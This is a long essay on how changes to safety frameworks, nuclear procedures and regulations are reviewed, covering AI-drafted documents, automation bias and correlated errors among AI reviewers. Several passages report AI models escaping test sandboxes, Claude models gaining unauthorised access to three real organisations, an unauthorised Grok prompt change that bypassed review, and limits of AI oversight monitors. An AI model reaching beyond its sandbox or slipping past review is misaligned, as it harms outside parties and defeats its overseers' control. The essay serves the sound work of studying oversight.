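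Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A committee of the board oversees the process. The group's members can bring technical knowledge to both the wording and the policy, but they work for the people they advise. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind committed to reassessing the framework at least once a year, including whether the company had followed it.

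### Checking the text and judging the policy

A reviewer may be asked to check whether the text says what its authors intended, or whether the change itself is wise. A careful second reader can do the first check. Judging whether the change is wise requires different knowledge, the authority to stop the change, and no stake in the result.

A reviewer checking only the wording would have approved Anthropic's policy change of May 2025. The change affected which thieves the company's security for dangerous models had to stop. The earlier policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who were both very skilled and under a government's control. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, so the security no longer had to stop employees who met just one of the two descriptions.

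Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote. In effect, it replaced an "and" with an "or", so the security had to cover less. The change was deliberate. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that few employees could steal one. A proofreader could confirm that the new footnote matched this intention, but a security specialist might still dispute the argument.

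*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes Anthropic's policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry recommendations on its own.

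In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The main argument for the change, given in the current policy, is that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

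Under its new rule, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, and its own protections are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor has weak safeguards.

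That gap is deliberate and follows from the argument about pace. The objection is that a careless competitor is also the most likely source of commercial pressure to cut corners, so the promise lapses when Anthropic would find it hardest to keep. Version 3.1 added that the company may pause whenever it chooses, but does not require it to. The disagreement is about how competitors would respond to a pause and how far to trust the company's judgement without a binding rule.

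A developer may also change a rule after failing to meet it. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and its new policy extended the limit to six months. The company had also failed to design some tests around a required safety margin, and the new policy dropped the specific margin because nobody could yet calculate one with confidence. Anthropic said that the lapses posed minimal risk and that the short interval had led to frequent tests rather than thorough ones.

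Those reasons may be good, but people who have just missed a deadline are badly placed to judge whether the rule or their work was at fault, so someone else should decide. Anthropic recognises this problem in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, where it promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it. The promise applies only to the Roadmap, not to the policy's thresholds.

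Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of old goals. One goal, dated 19 February 2026, was to build by January 2027 an internal method for finding ways around the company's safeguards that at least matched the combined efforts of outside bounty hunters. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, and readers can check that claim against the original wording.

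### Reviewers from outside

Commercial pressure is the main reason to want outside reviewers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a competitive race to the bottom "very real", although he argues that good practice also spreads between companies and that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. He is one of the two people who propose changes to the policy.

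Under Anthropic's current policy, an outside organisation that reviews its Risk Reports must have no financial interest in the company, and the individual reviewers must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

These conditions are stricter than most workplaces could set for a second reader, but the review comes late. Anthropic sends the report to the outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The reviewers have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it is working towards getting their comments before the board's review.

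At least one outside reviewer has publicly challenged an AI developer's risk assessment. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

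METR and Anthropic disagreed again about the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk from the models of 15 July was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research only a week before 15 July. The reason it gave for the revision is coherent, and the timing does not show that it moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. A reviewer with authority over the change could have asked whether the July models crossed the threshold under the old wording and under the new, and published both answers.

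Anthropic says none of its current models has crossed the AI self-improvement threshold. The company told prospective investors that it might cross the threshold soon and that it had not always been quick to notice when progress sped up, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites a TechCrunch report. It is considering another change to the policy to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models.

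METR's independence has limits. When it reviewed a different section of the August report in October, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed some wording and part of their method, but none of their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but were unlikely to discover facts it left out.

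METR saw much more for its November work. It also gained the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether this affected its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to trust its interpretation of evidence that it says could be read in several ways.

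All of these reviews examined how Anthropic applied its policy. The trust gained the power to request such a review in April 2026 but had not used that power for the August report, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's procedure for changing the policy includes no equivalent outside review.

### When a change or a setting escapes review

In May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot that answers users on the social network X, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its code review process for prompts.

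The change to Grok's prompt never reached xAI's reviewers, so their skill made no difference. The company said it would add controls to stop employees changing the prompt without review, publish Grok's prompts and monitor its answers around the clock. Only the controls could stop a bad change before it took effect. Outsiders can compare versions of the published prompts, but this can help only if xAI publishes the prompt that is actually running.

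Anthropic's failures in 2026 involved the settings of safety tests. The company was testing whether its models could break into computer systems, and the targets were supposed to be fictional and isolated from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

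Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, attributes the test's open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. Two organisations can each check their own half of a test and still disagree about which of them was meant to close the connection. Before the test starts, somebody has to try to reach the internet from inside it, the equivalent of a walkdown at a nuclear plant.

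The incidents took place between April and July, and Anthropic found them only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs. If each of the three incidents took up a single run, a reviewer reading 1,000 random runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them, so spot checks of the records were a poor substitute for checking the configuration.

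PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked specifically for signs that models could reach the internet during its review. Anthropic knew to look for this because of what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations and notified the three organisations. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the company also temporarily halted some training, strengthened its security procedures and reorganised to prevent further breaches.

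The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a problem that went unnoticed for longer, on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the missing filters increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But its February Risk Report had not considered these platforms, and the company has since raised its rating of the overall risk at that time from very low to low.

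A reviewer of the February report could have followed every step of the argument and still missed this gap, because the text contained no false statement about the platforms. Finding it required a separate list of every place where people could use the models, to compare with the places the report covered. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist.

### What developers must publish

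California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so it first has to decide whether each change is material. Anthropic's footnote about insiders would have been a hard case, since it was only a few words long but changed who the security had to stop.

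The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to include a changelog with every update to their safety framework, explaining how and why they changed it. They must give the EU's AI Office the updated framework within five business days. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

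Under both sets of rules, a developer can weaken its framework without an outsider's prior approval, whereas a US nuclear plant needs the regulator's approval to weaken its emergency plan. Having to explain the change in public may still discourage some bad changes, because the initiator may think harder before proposing a lower standard. It does less to prevent accidental errors, because the initiator has not noticed them.

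Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles legal requirements, including those of SB 53, in separate compliance documents. Someone checking whether a changed threshold has the legally required justification would therefore have to compare both sets of documents, whose thresholds may differ.

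## What changes when an AI writes the draft

When an AI drafts a rule change, the initiator becomes the draft's first reviewer. The initiator still decides what needs changing and instructs the AI, but then reads a finished text instead of writing one. The designated reviewer is therefore the second person to check the wording.

Having an AI write the draft could be an improvement, because two people then check it instead of one. But someone who only reads a rule can miss choices they would have had to make if they had written it. Seeing the AI's answer also primes the initiator's check.

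Another danger is that nobody knows why the draft says what it does. If a reviewer asks a human author why a vent monitor's threshold is 200, the author can name the drawing that supplied the airflow, and the reviewer can find out that the drawing is old. An initiator who used an AI may know only that 200 looked reasonable. They can ask the AI to explain, but its explanation might not describe how it arrived at the number. If the AI also writes the entry in the bases document, the plant could have an official rationale for a threshold that no person has calculated.

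The initiator may not notice this gap. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that look for security flaws in software, cites research in which people who received fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood but learned the least.

The initiator's signature is also harder to interpret. At a nuclear plant it normally confirms that the initiator wrote the draft and intended what it says, but someone who signs an AI's draft can honestly confirm intent only for the decision points they have thought about.

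The table compares the two kinds of draft and gives the basis for each difference.

| | Human draft | AI draft | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of error | Miscopied numbers, missing words, faulty calculations | Also plausible details that belong to other designs | Observed in one nuclear safety chapter |
| Fluency | Awkward wording may show where the author was unsure | Doubtful passages can read as smoothly as sound ones | Inferred |
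| Volume | Limited by the author's time | Hundreds of pages in a day | Reported for one licensing document; effect on review measured in software |
| Reasons | The author can usually explain each choice | The text may cite sources, but perhaps nobody made the choice | Citations observed; loss of reasons inferred |
| Accountability | The author answers for their own words | The initiator answers for words they only read | Inferred |

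### AI drafts of nuclear safety documents

The most detailed public test on a nuclear document comes from Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laboratory used a Microsoft tool to write the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The tool searched the project's design documents for relevant passages and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, which wrote the text. Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the chapter.

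One error in the AI's draft was to give the containment building's maximum leak rate at the test pressure as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second. The design document sets the limit at 5,500, and no source supports the higher figure. A building that leaked 8,000 would pass under the draft even though it exceeded the real limit. A reader without the design document would have no reason to suspect the draft's figure, and Vogtle's thresholds presented the same difficulty.

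Other errors apparently came from the model's general knowledge of reactors. The analysts found references to boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which the design did not rely on. They also found the thermal power listed as 600 megawatts, although the test facility can host reactors of no more than 20 megawatts. Human authors also sometimes borrow from another plant's documents, but they usually know they are doing it.

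The draft also lacked important information, partly because some design values did not exist yet and partly because the tool could not read tables or images in the source documents. A tool that cannot read tables would be a poor choice for emergency classification, because plants set out many of the thresholds in tables.

Some faults were easy to see, such as repeated passages, leftover instructions and first-person comments. These may have helped the analysts by making them distrust the rest. A better model would produce fewer of these obvious faults, but its remaining errors might be just as serious.

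Newer models did better in a comparison on one section of the chapter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both gave the correct leak limit, but GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in abnormal conditions. Sinha Roy and colleagues gave Claude full marks for accuracy, technical meaning, completeness and citations. One section is too little text to show how often either model makes mistakes.

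The analysts estimated that starting from the AI's draft would save about half the usual effort, but nobody timed them. The researchers also did not plant errors or count how many the analysts missed, so the study shows what kinds of mistake an AI can make but not how well experts catch them.

In March 2026, the department reported a faster test with a different tool, Everstar's Gordian. According to *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026), Gordian turned a preliminary safety analysis into 208 pages of licensing text in one day, which would normally take a team four to six weeks. The department's principle is that experts design the work and validate the result, while the AI speeds up the work in between. One expert evaluated the output in this test.

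Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds that the department wants AI to write drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. The expert judged the document typical of a "Revision 0", the first version of a controlled document. A spokesperson also said that the tool needed to get better at telling safety limits from operational ranges, a problem the department did not mention in its own announcement.

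An operational range covers a plant's normal running values, while a safety limit is a value the plant must not pass. Confusing the two in a decision rule would be serious. An AI could copy a number correctly from the right document, cite the right page and still put the wrong kind of number in the rule. A reviewer who only checked that the number matched the source would approve it.

Both tests involved licensing documents, which the regulator reviews before a reactor operates. But changes to an existing plant's procedures often get no outside review beforehand. In slides on the NRC's website, Nuclearn, which sells AI to the nuclear industry, asks whether a plant could entirely automate its evaluations under 10 CFR 50.59. Plants use that regulation to decide whether a change to equipment or procedures needs the NRC's approval. If an AI both drafted a change and decided that it needed no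 approval, the same misunderstanding could lead it to write a faulty rule and to keep that rule from the people most likely to notice the fault.

The regulator itself, the NRC, is testing commercial language models. Its inventory of internal AI uses lists more efficient drafting of non-sensitive material among the expected benefits.

### A plan to draft transport regulations

In January 2026, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. ProPublica based its account on departmental records and interviews with six employees.

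According to notes of a meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. He wanted the department to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House's regulatory review office, in 30 days. He said the rules did not have to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough". One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

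At a demonstration in December, the presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. He was not very worried about false statements in the output, because staff would deal with them. One employee took this to mean that staff would be proofreading. A proofreader would need the engineering sources to notice that a pressure limit is too high. The department did not answer ProPublica's questions, so there is no official account of what the human reviewers would have to check.

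Gemini's sample document looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. That text has legal force and would contain the decision rules.

The argument for the plan is speed, since a complex regulation can take years. Some of the outside experts ProPublica consulted thought AI could save time as a closely supervised research assistant. They also warned that federal rules must rest on reasoned decisions, and that an agency could violate this requirement by leaving too much to the AI. So an agency that cannot explain why it chose a limit has a legal problem as well as a safety problem.

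The department may also have too few people to do the checking. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. But the public can normally comment on a proposed federal rule before it becomes final, so outsiders can catch errors that the staff miss, which they can't do for a nuclear plant's procedures.

### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

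The main worry about all these arrangements is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) applies the idea to nuclear safety reviews and distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice, such as a leak limit of 10,500. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the machine did not point it out.

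Correcting an AI's work often takes more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The reviewer of a procedure faces a similar imbalance, because objecting to a change means explaining why and delaying it, while approving it only requires a signature.

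Wrong advice can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
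|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right. The figures don't include ratings of the same mammograms made without a suggestion, so we can't tell from them how much of the drop the bad advice caused.

Stein reports a large randomised study with such a baseline. Clinicians diagnosed written cases, and accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice without explanations.

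Neither of these studies tested text written by a language model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study that did involve such a model, and reports significant automation bias in the physicians' diagnoses even when the model was wrong. The model's confident, polished prose is a plausible cause, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

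The evidence for automation bias is weaker for experts doing their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully, or gave experts an unfamiliar task. The bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies that found none. A plant's reviewers are experts doing familiar work, so the highest figures probably overstate how much the bias affects them.

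Evidence from hospitals also suggests that professionals don't simply adopt what an AI writes. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not reliably tell which notes came from physicians who had a chatbot's report. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the report wholesale, but it does not show that they would have caught an error in it, because physicians who ignored the report would have produced the same result.

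*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that when hospitals tried AI-written replies to patients' messages, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of the ones they used. Drafts that obviously need work may keep readers attentive, but people might read less carefully if 99 out of 100 drafts were right.

Human review can remove errors from a machine's draft. *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. A missing "or potential loss" is such an omission.

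### Remedies for automation bias

For a decision rule, the most suitable remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI recommendations. An independent check works on the same principle, but here the initiator would commit to an answer as well as the reviewer. The initiator could write down the expected threshold, or the class for each of the 27 barrier combinations, before asking the AI for a draft. This would replace some of the thinking the initiator used to do while writing.

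Stein recommends several other measures. In earlier experiments, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but merely following a procedure did not give the same protection. Pilots benefited more from training that included deliberate automation failures than from warnings that the automation might fail. Stein also suggests that reviewers regularly do some reviews without AI to keep the skill needed to notice its mistakes.

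He recognises that slow document reviews have advantages over work in cockpits and emergency wards. Reviewers have time, several people look at the document, and they must write down their reasons. But he expects habits to form over months as the AI keeps being right. Written reasons also lose much of their value if the reviewer copies them from the AI.

Nobody appears to have directly tested how well reviewers catch errors in AI-drafted safety procedures. Researchers could do this by planting errors in drafts written by people and by an AI, giving the drafts to qualified reviewers, and comparing how many errors they missed in each kind. Stein wrote in July 2026 that direct evidence on automation bias in AI-assisted nuclear regulatory review was still limited because few organisations had started working this way.

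### When drafts arrive faster than people can read them

AI also changes how many drafts a reviewer has to read. The best evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges them.

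The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By the end, it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
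| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer was 2.09 times the earlier level, and there were also more developers, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The percentages therefore understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase if all the figures cover the same period.

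After the loss of human review, the company still merged most pull requests, though the rate slipped from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He et al. conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but not that the lost review had contributed little. They say they can't rule out less visible harms.

A flat revert rate is weak evidence that review held up, because engineers only revert a change after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people reading the code may notice fewer problems. Engineers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found no sign that developers made unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written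 changes, but they did not know which files each fix touched.

Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, and the revert rate fell only because other work grew faster. The merge rate is even less informative, since a lenient reviewer merges good and bad changes alike.

The revert rate would reveal almost nothing about a decision rule, because an error in the rule can go unnoticed for years. Vogtle's miscalculated thresholds were in force for five years, and their revert rate over that time was zero.

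Reviewers at the software company still examined AI-written changes. They wrote about 9% more comments on pull requests labelled as AI-written, and took about 20% longer to merge them, compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones, though those from all five were merged faster. The paper suggests that the AI's changes may have been smaller and more focused.

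Reviewers seem to pay less attention to everything in the queue, not only to AI-written changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other changes, until the two rates were about the same. AI-written changes were less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

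Even if a plant banned AI from its emergency classification rules, using AI to rewrite hundreds of maintenance procedures might leave the same few reviewers less time for a human-written change to the barrier rule. The plant could prevent this by limiting the number of drafts it sends to each reviewer, whether a person or AI wrote them.

### Fewer errors in the draft, more in the final rule

An AI could make fewer mistakes than a person in the draft and still leave more in the approved procedure. The example below uses invented numbers to show how.

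| | Human draft | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points with an error | 3% | 1% |
| Errors that the reviewer misses | 10% | 40% |
| Decision points with an escaped error | 0.3% | 0.4% |

In 1,000 decision points, the human author makes 30 errors and the reviewer misses 3 of them. The AI makes only 10, but the reviewer misses 4. The AI's draft would lead to a safer rule only if the reviewer missed fewer than 30% of its errors.

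The reviewer might miss a larger share of errors because of automation bias, and because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The errors may also be harder to spot if the AI has replaced obvious slips with plausible wrong numbers. But nobody has measured a miss rate for AI-drafted rules, and 40% could be far too high.

The example also assumes that the initiator passes on the AI's draft without checking it. Suppose the initiator does check it and, like the reviewer, misses 40% of the errors, so 4 of the 10 reach the reviewer. If the two people's misses are independent, 1.6 errors escape. At the level Swain and Guttmann call high dependence, the reviewer misses 70% of what the initiator missed, and 2.8 escape. Both numbers are lower than the 3 errors that escape from the human draft, so in this example the AI helps if the initiator actually acts as the first reviewer.

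More drafting could cancel that benefit. If the AI makes changes so easy to draft that the plant revises 3,000 decision points a year instead of 1,000, a rate of 1.6 escaped errors per 1,000 would mean 4.8 a year, compared with 3 before. This calculation leaves out any old errors that the extra revisions might correct.

### What an AI draft can make easier

An AI can give a source for every threshold, which a busy human author may not do. In the Idaho comparison, Claude cited the document and section for each technical detail. A reviewer could open the cited section and check a leak limit in a minute or two.

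Precise citations may also protect against automation bias better than explanations do. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A section number makes checking easy, but a persuasive paragraph about why the threshold is reasonable does so only if the reviewer can test each step.

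The reviewer still has to open the source and judge whether it is the right one. An AI could take the vent's airflow from an out-of-date drawing and cite that drawing correctly. A plant could reduce this risk by limiting the tool's search to current, approved documents chosen by someone other than the initiator.

AI tools may also find problems in the sources. A Department of Energy spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian could identify missing or inconsistent information that several human reviews might miss. The department has an interest in the project's success and gave no count of the problems found. Sinha Roy and colleagues expect such tools to find every place where documents mention a particular part of a design. A search like that would be valuable because it could show which emergency action levels depend on a monitor before somebody replaces the monitor or takes it out of service.

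An AI can also quickly write a second draft from the same sources without seeing the first, whereas a human author would remember it. If one draft gives a threshold of 100 and the other gives 200, at least one is wrong, and the initiator knows which value to check. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the threshold is right, because two drafts from the same model and documents can easily contain the same mistake.

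Sinha Roy and colleagues found that the tool's output was not reproducible, and that small changes to its search settings affected what the draft covered. With one setting, the draft described the reactor building in detail but did not reliably cover the cooling systems. Two drafts will also differ in most of their sentences, so a difference in meaning will be hard to find, much as it was after the reformatting at Cooper. The initiator should therefore compare the drafts' thresholds and the resulting emergency classes rather than their wording.

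A plant should not let an AI rewrite a whole procedure to change one line. The initiator can ask the AI for only the new line, insert it in the approved text, and use software to confirm that nothing else has changed. The reviewer then has to derive only one decision point from the sources, and can ask the initiator to explain it without the AI's help.

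## Using an AI as one of the reviewers

An AI can also check a draft someone else wrote. It can quickly read a procedure as long as Cooper's 274 pages, and it has no career to protect when it questions a threshold set by a department head. How much it helps depends on whether it replaces a human reviewer and on which errors it misses.

| Arrangement | Errors the AI could add to the catch | Errors the AI could share with the drafter |
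|---|---|---|
| A person drafts and an AI checks | Contradictions between distant pages, miscopied numbers | Mistakes in the source documents or the initiator's instructions |
| An AI drafts, another AI checks, and then a person reviews | Slips that the drafting model makes only occasionally | Mistakes in the sources or instructions, and false beliefs that both models learned in training |
| A person drafts, and a second person and an AI both check | Contradictions and miscopied numbers that the second person missed | Mistakes in the sources or instructions, which the second person may also share |

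Suppose a human reviewer misses 10 errors in 100 and an AI misses 50. If the AI replaces the reviewer, 50 errors go undetected instead of 10. If both check, and they miss errors independently, only 5 go undetected. But if the AI also misses every error that the reviewer misses, 10 still go undetected.

### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

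On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and size. In a third test, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions. The differences between their ratings and human ratings were also correlated across models.

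These percentages show how alike two models' answers are when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The similarity matters because a reviewer that arrives at the drafter's wrong number will approve it. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement exaggerates how similar accurate models are. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its maximum possible value. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same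 accuracy would.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this increase in similarity. In a separate test with nine models as judges, each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

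### Newer models and different companies

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two reviewers each missed 10% of errors, and their misses were correlated to the same degree, the second would miss about 60% of the errors the first missed. That is slightly above the level Swain and Guttmann call high dependence.

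Pairing models from different companies made almost no difference to how correlated they were. Among six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google models.

Better models can have more correlated errors and still fail together less often. Five small open models in the same test were wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. The error rates and correlations imply that two of the small models would both be wrong in about 16% of cases, and two of the three leading models in about 5%. If the leading models' errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.6% of cases. Upgrading both models therefore reduces shared errors, but by much less than their individual accuracy suggests. Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would all disagree with a wrong key.

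The leading models shared far fewer errors with the small ones (a correlation of 0.07). But a majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the weaker models diluted the votes of the stronger ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found similar limits with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. A rough estimate for panels of people was four to six independent votes.

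Reviewers of a procedure do not have to vote, because one objection is enough if somebody checks it against the sources. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. But the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so a plant should look into a lone objection even if every other model approves.

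### How many errors AI reviewers find

Most measurements of AI reviewers come from software. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 174 code changes, each known to have introduced a fault. The best systems found about a third of the faults. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. An organisation that judged it by how sensible its comments looked would have greatly overestimated the share of faults it finds.

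In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 program fixes written by AI. All had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed each fix at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

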